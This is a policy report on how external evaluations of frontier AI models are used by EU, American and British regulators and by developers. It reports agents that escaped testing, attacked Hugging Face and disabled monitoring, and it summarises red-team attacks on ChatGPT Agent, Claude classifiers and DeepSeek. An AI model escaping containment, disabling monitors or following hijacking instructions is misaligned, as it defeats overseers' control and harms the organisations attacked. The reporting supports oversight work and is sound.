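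The July regulation adds a quicker route. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This requires a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that an infringement seems likely at first sight. An outside evaluation could support such a finding, for example by revealing an obvious danger that the developer's own evaluation had missed, but a danger without an apparent infringement would not be enough. A company might challenge the power in court, since the Act's own articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* said the draft regulation created no new substantive obligations.

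Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, under strict confidentiality. An evaluator whose work supports a fine can therefore expect the developer's experts to scrutinize it. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the risks from the model change significantly, so a later evaluation could revive the case.

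### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office seems so far to have used only its power to request information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 AI companies about possible copyright violations as well as security risks. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

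The requests concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports another meeting on 23 November. Neither notice mentions a qualified alert.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Commission will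 not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Article 55 tells developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. But the same article applies only to general-purpose models, and the definition of those excludes prototypes. Under the official's compromise, oddly, the Commission could punish a developer after an agent escaped but could not have made the developer test its containment beforehand. If the critics are right, even an alarming finding about a model that a company never releases may have no legal use in the EU.

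Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may begin in December or January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk, despite the exemption for research. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the answers. Both companies signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning their model was involved. A missed deadline would be easier to prove than a failure to assess the risk properly.

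### American state laws

The United States has no federal statute on evaluating frontier models, so several states have passed their own. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| Law | Who must be evaluated? | By whom? | Who receives the result? | What is published? | What follows from a bad result? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers assess their own catastrophic risks | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The state emergency office gets summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Nothing automatic; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own duties | 1 January 2026 |
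| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs designated by the state, if a company hires one | The client; the state gets a yearly report on the IVO's methods | The criteria for becoming an IVO | Nothing automatic | The state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors, if a company commissions a covered audit | The audited company | Details of registered auditors | Nothing automatic for the company; an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration | 1 January 2029 |
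| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | A competent and financially independent auditor | — | — | — | 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers assess their own catastrophic risks | The developer | A new office in the state's financial regulator | A safety framework and reports on new models | Nothing automatic; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the law's own duties | 1 January 2027 |
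| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | — | — | — | Passed in May 2026; start of pilot — |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. They apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does at least a billion dollars of damage. A developer must report a serious safety incident within 15 days under SB 53 and within 72 hours under the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An evaluation that found such a risk would then have been grounds for a sanction, but the governor had the ban removed before the law was final.

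Under SB 53, a finding can still trigger a legal duty if the developer has committed to act on it in its own safety framework. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), whose summary also covers SB 53, developers must comply with the safety framework they publish. If a company promises to delay any model that can take over a defended network, and a test shows that its new model can do so, the company must wait. California's attorney general could seek a fine if it did not. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" has no such duty, so the law is easier to enforce against developers that make precise promises.

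#### Evaluators that nobody has to use

California's SB 813 aims to make private evaluators more trustworthy. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), including technical expertise, independent conclusions and management of conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO over failings such as poor cybersecurity or misleading reports.

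The law does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Each IVO must send California a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance, but the law does not require it to report its findings about the models it tests.

The main legal use of an IVO's work in California will be as evidence in lawsuits. If someone claims that a model harmed them, the fact that the developer had an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording oddly refers to the audit having taken place rather than to its result, though a court would presumably want to know both.

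An earlier version of the bill went much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a state-approved body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Dropping this presumption was right while nobody has agreed what a certificate should require, because an unreliable audit could have protected a careless company. But dropping it also removed the strongest reason for a developer to pay for an audit that is not legally required. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes another abandoned idea, a commission on AI safety standards.

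Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California from 2029 without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If that definition also applies to AB 1405, a test of what a model can do, such as METR's time-horizon measurement, would probably fall outside it. AB 1405 also forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report misconduct. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. This is weaker than the rule for American company auditors, who since the Enron scandal have had to wait a year.

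Unlike California, Illinois requires developers to be audited. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Illinois law requires yearly audits of large frontier developers for catastrophic risk. But it does not specify who approves the auditors. By 2028, Illinois will require audits without having a list of good evaluators. California should have criteria for good evaluators by then, but it will not require developers to use them. A developer could satisfy the Illinois law by hiring an independent verification organization (IVO) that California has designated. Accenture would find it hard to meet the requirement of financial independence if it wanted to audit Anthropic.

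Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems in use rather than frontier models. Companies can volunteer a system for assessment against the state's risk standards, and those whose systems pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

### Federal promises and proposals

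On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

A company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The accord may have one indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that falsely advertised a clean audit could face such action, but one that openly dropped its auditor or hired a lenient one probably would not. The accord therefore creates no legal use for a finding, although it may lead to more findings that a later law could use.

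Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in Congress in July 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would require independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess very large frontier developers every six months to verify that they were reducing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop standards for the evaluations. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced but not passed.

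A rival discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the IVOs and would override some state laws. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. That would stop a developer from suing over a harsh report. But it would also protect an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model, and the people harmed could not recover damages from the IVO.

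Both proposals would use the evaluation mainly as evidence of compliance. If Congress passed one that overrode the Illinois law, the strength of the federal version would matter a great deal. Requiring an assessment every six months instead of every year would help little if the law did not require anyone to act on a bad result.

### Britain without a statute

In Britain a finding reaches ministers more directly than in either place, because AISI is part of a government department. Its staff can brief the technology secretary the day they get a result, but no law requires them to or specifies how the minister must respond. The minister can ask the developer to fix a problem, warn the public or other departments, or propose legislation, but cannot order the company to delay the model based on AISI's test.

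Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to observe conduct, require the people responsible to justify it, and impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. AISI can observe some conduct when developers let it. Parliament's committees can obtain some justification by questioning ministers and inviting companies to explain themselves. Nobody in Britain can impose consequences on a frontier developer as such. Rost contrasts such gaps with American regulation of medical devices, where the authority can recall a product or withdraw its approval.

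Existing regulators can act against organisations that use a model. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a "skilled person" review, in which an independent expert examines a regulated firm's activities at the firm's expense. If AISI found that a popular model was easy to trick, the authority could order a review of a bank that relied on it and then restrict how the bank used the model. The data protection regulator can also inspect an organisation that handles personal data carelessly. In both cases AISI's finding would be a reason to investigate, but the regulator would have to gather its own evidence of a breach.

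This approach works reasonably well for a fault that shows up in one industry, but badly for a model that helps people attack computer networks, because no sector regulator supervises the users who pose the danger.

The laws and arrangements discussed so far give findings these legal uses:

| Legal use | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU AI Act; SB 53; RAISE Act |
| Trigger for a duty | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, if the developer's own framework sets one; in the EU, a panel alert permits action but does not require it |
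| Evidence of compliance | EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice; Illinois SB 315; audits under AB 1405; in lawsuits, SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot; the FRONTIER AI Act, if it passes |
| Ground for a sanction | EU AI Act |

A test result showing that a model is dangerous can directly justify restrictions only in the EU. The American states can punish a developer for hiding a result or breaking a promise, but a developer that reports such a result and has made no promise about it can generally release the model.

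### The case for IVOs and the objections

American lawmakers have turned to IVOs partly because states cannot easily hire people who know how to test frontier models. Licensing lets a state draw on private expertise while keeping some control over who provides it. It also saves courts, insurers and smaller agencies from judging each evaluator themselves. An evaluator that signs up to a voluntary standard such as AEF-1 can ignore it with few consequences, whereas an IVO that lowers its standards could lose its licence and its business.

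Supporters compare this with financial auditing. Citizen Portal reports that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told a hearing on AB 1405 that businesses would not work without audited accounts. The public seems receptive. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom in which 70 per cent of Americans called IVOs an important first step. In another survey they cite, respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, and rated IVOs combined with other checks at least as highly as IVOs alone. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents SB 813 as a response to Washington's failure to act.

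#### Capture

A developer can still influence a licensed evaluator. Under SB 813 the developer chooses and pays its IVO, as factories in Gujarat once did with their pollution auditors. If several IVOs hold licences, developers can choose the least demanding one. The state must also include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help identify standards. Their knowledge is useful, and the law requires safety experts too, but a company could push for standards that its tests already meet.

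Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator for disputes over access, and a public oversight body to approve each IVO and check that its requests for information are proportionate. Under their proposal, an IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't obtain a pass by withholding documents. Quoting the survey on combined checks, they warn that an IVO without the right to demand information from a developer would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". SB 813 does not give IVOs that right.

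#### A narrow focus on catastrophe

The Illinois law and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks, an approach that Kalkar and colleagues criticise. If one company uses a model to draft emails and another uses the same model to screen job applicants, only the second use may need an independent check, but testing the model for catastrophic risks would not show this.

Organisations that use AI often lack the information to run such a check themselves. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency could not provide it reliably or on time, which hindered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information with IVOs that assess products built on their models. The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models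 to give some information to companies that build on them.

The objection is a good argument for additional laws but a weaker one against the existing ones. Only the developer can prevent some catastrophes, and a school or employer cannot be expected to test for them. The narrow focus would do more harm if people came to treat a licence to test for bioweapons as proof of general competence.

#### Missing standards

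Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told the hearing on AB 1405 that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. She warned that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance (2025), a lobby group for software companies, also opposed the bill. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but Kalkar and colleagues, who favour IVOs, also note that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of standards and rely on whatever guidance exists.

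This is the most serious objection to laws that reward a good result, because a company in Connecticut could use a pass from a weak assessment to defend itself against someone its system had harmed. It is less serious for laws that only require an evaluation and make the evaluator explain it, since those can start with imperfect methods. California plans to spend until 2028 working on criteria, and it would use that time better if some developers had to undergo evaluations meanwhile.

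A law of that kind would also need to specify who sees the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the oversight body, and also to a regulator or court if the developer has to correct something. The public would get a statement of the overall result, the exact system and conditions it applies to, and its limits. Standards bodies would receive anonymous data on common failures. Under such a law, California would learn that a model had taken over a network in 6 of 20 attempts, whereas under SB 813 it would learn only how the IVO had designed the test.

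## Which findings have changed a decision?

Officials who receive a finding may ignore it, or cite it in support of something they had already decided. A finding counts as used only if it meets three conditions:

- The decision-maker cites the finding.
- The decision follows soon enough for a connection to be plausible.
- There is reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

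The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what officials would have done without the finding. It helps to know what they were already planning, what else they had heard, and how they reacted to similar news. A finding's use is strong if it meets all three conditions, partial if officials would probably have decided much the same without it, and weak if they cite it but no decision follows.

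The test misses some influence. AISI can brief ministers privately, and they may act on what they hear without mentioning it. Research can also gradually change how officials understand a problem without settling any one decision, as the American policy researcher Carol Weiss described in 1979. This may be common in AI policy, but it is hard to trace to a particular evaluation.

### Safeguards that developers repaired

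The strongest cases involve developers rather than regulators. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the flaws CAISI and AISI had found in their safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later found two new security flaws by attacking the released version. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and this succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

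Without CAISI, the flaws would probably have remained in OpenAI's product for longer. OpenAI would presumably have fixed them if its own staff had found them, but they were still there after the product's release, and CAISI itself had nearly dismissed them.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, looking for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and after each round OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain its classifiers.

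Granados Hernández wrote that OpenAI fixed all these weaknesses before it released GPT-5. OpenAI says it "triaged" (assessed and sorted) the reports and describes what some of them led to, but it doesn't claim that every report produced a fix.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models, some of them before release. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes several kinds of attack that disguised harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually, but one attack led it to restructure its safeguards to resist the whole class of similar attacks. The restructuring is good evidence that the finding mattered, because a company is unlikely to redesign a working system merely to please a tester.

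All of this evidence comes from interested parties. The developers were describing how they themselves responded to findings. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, attributes the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither company listed the reports that led to no change, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the reported weaknesses they fixed. There are good security reasons not to publish such a list, but an institute could publish the totals.

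Some of the fixes may also have mattered less than they appear to. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI points out that without these advantages, real attackers would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. This still counts as strong use of the findings, because the developers cited them and quickly acted on weaknesses they had apparently missed.

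### What British officials did about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own tests of the model's hacking ability soon afterwards. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

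With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but a single success was enough to justify a warning. More importantly, AISI said that the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

Officials responded quickly:

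- On 15 April, two ministers wrote to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, cited AISI's tests and asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings.
- On 21 April, the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, cited AISI and told them to assess the new risks in line with their existing legal duties.
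- On 15 May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) summarises. It told financial firms to find and repair software flaws faster. The text published by the FCA does not mention AISI and says the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations.
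- In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) used AISI's results to support its judgement that AI had significantly increased cyber risks to the financial system.

The letters and the July report therefore meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. On 13 April Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to discuss the model with financial institutions within two weeks, but did not mention AISI's results as a reason. The government's notice about the ministers' letter, carried in WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), says the letter followed the announcement of new models' abilities. Anthropic's announcement had evidently already alarmed officials.

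The reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also suggests that test results didn't drive the alarm about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests but caused less alarm when it came out. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 seems to have come out later, after officials had already issued their warnings.

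The ministers and Ofcom also described the same finding differently in their letters. The ministers called Mythos "substantially" more capable than earlier models, while Ofcom called it "incrementally" more capable at exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI had reported continued improvement on individual exercises and significant improvement on long attacks, so each letter may reflect a different part of the results. But the ministers and Ofcom gave much the same advice, which suggests the advice did not depend much on the size of the improvement.

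Officials made only partial use of AISI's findings, which probably influenced what they said more than whether they said anything. Without AISI's tests, ministers would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description of its own product, and a company may exaggerate how powerful its model is. The Bank also repeated AISI's warning that success in a simulation does not prove that a model can reliably attack well-defended targets, which probably kept its report from overstating the danger.

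#### The Frontier AI Trends Report

A result for one model loses relevance when a better model appears, so officials who plan months ahead also need to know the trend, which AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report provides. The Bank of England relied on the report when it said that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can often easily remove the open-weight models' safeguards. The Bank concluded that restricting access to closed models may give defenders more time but will not prevent misuse indefinitely.

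The estimate then reached the companies that the Bank supervises. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, repeated the figure of four to eight months in a summary for its members. A bank's security manager could therefore use AISI's evidence without reading an AI evaluation.

Kendall and Jarvis wrote in their letter that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, but AISI had measured only the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months and that it was unclear whether the latest models' faster progress was a new trend or a single jump. A business leader who read only the letter might have thought that every AI ability was doubling every four months.

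The British response also imposed no requirements on the developer, Anthropic. Ministers, Ofcom and the Bank told possible victims of an attack to improve their defences. This was reasonable, since companies needed stronger defences whatever Anthropic did, and Ofcom and the Bank had authority over telecoms operators and banks but not over AI developers.

The nearest thing to a new rule is a consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risks, which the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, have promised. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) says the consultation will consider issues relevant to frontier AI. If it leads to tougher requirements that cite AISI's tests, the case that AISI influences regulation will be stronger.

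### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had prominent political support but no clear effect on policy. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on that model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

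In the announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of one Chinese company's models cannot show that about foreign AI in general, and French or Canadian models might have done much better.

The announcement contains no new restriction. According to the same announcement, President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so the policy led to the finding. Before the plan, Texas and New York had already banned DeepSeek from state government devices, in January and February 2025 respectively, mainly because of concerns about data security and Chinese government access.

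On this evidence, use of the findings was weak, though the tests could still help a company decide whether to build a product on DeepSeek's models. A later restriction that relied on the hijacking results would raise that rating. But Lutnick's department had a political reason to welcome this result, so a better test of CAISI's influence would be whether the department acts on a finding against an American model.

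### The California Report and SB 53

The best example of expert advice shaping a law comes from California. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise him on regulating frontier models. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had argued for a high standard of evidence. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June. The report recommended more transparency from developers, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more third-party testing.

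Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure and incident-reporting duties, which he said he had based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, about 15 weeks after the final report.

The report probably influenced SB 53. Wiener added the bill's main duties after the report appeared. The governor had rejected Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, but signed this one, which followed advice he had commissioned. Other factors probably explain part of the change. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, leading developers already published safety policies, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

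But the legislature adopted only some of the advice. The experts wanted more testing by outsiders and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. SB 53 doesn't require developers to let outsiders test their models.

The report drew on published research and the history of other industries, such as tobacco, and included no model tests of its own. It is therefore a strong example of expert advice being used, but it doesn't show that an evaluator's test result changed a law. The advice may have been easier to adopt because it did not depend on any single test, so a developer could not discredit it by showing that one evaluator had used the wrong prompts.

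### Official action after the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face led to more official action than any evaluation had. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents. OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. So the public learned of the attack from the victim and the developer before METR and Redwood Research published their investigation.

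#### The federal investigation

A Senate inquiry followed, and on 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI developers. The investigation is weak evidence that the evaluators' findings had an effect, because a source cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI's disclosure. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency's chairman was already concerned about AI companies and that the attack had made the matter more urgent.

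The investigation could still give evaluators' work a new use. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that the FTC plans to demand information from METR and the companies. METR may hold evidence that developers redacted from its public reports. If the FTC obtains that evidence, it could check conclusions that the public has to take on trust, but developers may then show evaluators less.

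#### California's lawsuit

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena in October. In *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Lecher (2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames it on dangerous models in a flawed test environment. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which under California law is a harm to a community or a large number of people.

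No court has ruled on the claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He adds that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The outside investigators may have contributed to the case. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, the number METR and Redwood reported in August. But OpenAI published its own report at the same time, so the state's lawyers did not need the evaluators for that fact. Some of Bonta's other evidence came directly from OpenAI, including its admission that internal agents had been able to disable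 monitoring.

The attack itself was reason enough to sue. State attorneys general had also been looking into OpenAI on a wide range of subjects since at least June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). California would therefore probably have sued without METR and Redwood's report, and it made weak or at most partial use of their findings.

The investigation uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. Not all of them were successful attacks, and many may have been minor.

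The financial penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could count many more violations, for instance one for each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the most important thing a court could do is order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

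A case like this could eventually make evaluations more useful in court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. A published finding could be used the same way in a later case, because a developer would struggle to call a danger unforeseeable if AISI had already demonstrated it.

### Findings that changed little

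Some findings have had no visible consequence. In November, METR warned that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This warning was more serious than most of the flaws that developers fixed, but no law required Anthropic to act on it. Officials have also had little time to respond.

British officials had longer to act on a problem with technology suppliers. Under the Critical Third Parties regime, financial regulators can oversee suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. In July the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into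 operation. By then it had AISI's results, evidence from software companies and support from MPs, so a lack of evidence probably doesn't explain the delay.

Outside findings have changed releases, but no developer in the five cases clearly delayed a release because of one. OpenAI changed the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before release because of AISI's attacks. Anthropic also improved its classifiers before using them with new Claude models. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its own view of the danger, and it announced the restriction before AISI published its results.

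The export order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June may be an exception. It had a much larger effect than any of the fixes, but it is not publicly clear whose tests, if any, led officials to issue it. If they relied on a confidential CAISI evaluation, the order would be the most consequential use of an outside finding so far.

### Why developers' fixes come faster than rules

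The table compares how quickly people acted in each case and what they did.

| Finding | Who acted, and when | What they did | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI, within one business day | Fixed both flaws | Strong |
| AISI's and CAISI's attacks on safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic, during months of testing | Fixed weaknesses; Anthropic redesigned one system | Strong |
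| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | Ministers, 8 days after Anthropic announced the model; Ofcom, after 14 days; the Bank, after about three months | Issued warnings and promised a consultation | Partial |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek | Lutnick, in the announcement | Criticised foreign AI | Weak |
| California Report | Legislature and governor, about 15 weeks after the final version | Passed SB 53 | Strong, but for advice rather than tests |
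| METR and Redwood's investigation | California, about 17 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure of the attack | Sued OpenAI | Weak or partial |

The comparison favours developers partly because they choose which successes to publicise, and because a regulator's inaction is easier to notice than a company's decision to leave a flaw alone. A reported fix may also be incomplete. California's complaint says that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI reportedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

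Even allowing for this, the difference is probably real. A developer can learn exactly what is wrong from a report of a security flaw, and the tester can repeat the attack to check the repair. A minister who knows that Mythos can take over a weakly defended network still has to decide whether to restrict the model, make companies improve their defences or wait for better evidence, and then justify that choice to the people it burdens.

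Developers also gain from most fixes. Repairing a flaw makes the product safer for paying customers and seldom reduces sales, whereas delaying a release costs money and may help a competitor. The record therefore shows that developers will act on an outside finding when the fix is cheap and benefits them, but it provides little evidence that they would decide not to sell a model because of one.

Whether a finding changes a decision also depends on the evaluator's authority to act on it. When AISI discovered in August that agents had gone beyond the limits of one of its own tests, it could pause its riskiest tests without asking anyone. AISI told OpenAI, whose models were involved, about the problem on 3 August, and OpenAI later promised to work on clearer procedures for reporting such incidents. AISI had no such authority over Anthropic in the Mythos case.

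Writing a law should take longer than releasing a patch, because a mistaken law is harder to reverse. A single test result rarely justifies a law that will apply to many companies for years. But delay is harder to defend when a regulator already has the power to act and the decision concerns one model. The EU AI Office has been in that position only since August 2026, so no completed case yet shows whether it will act on an outside evaluator's finding.
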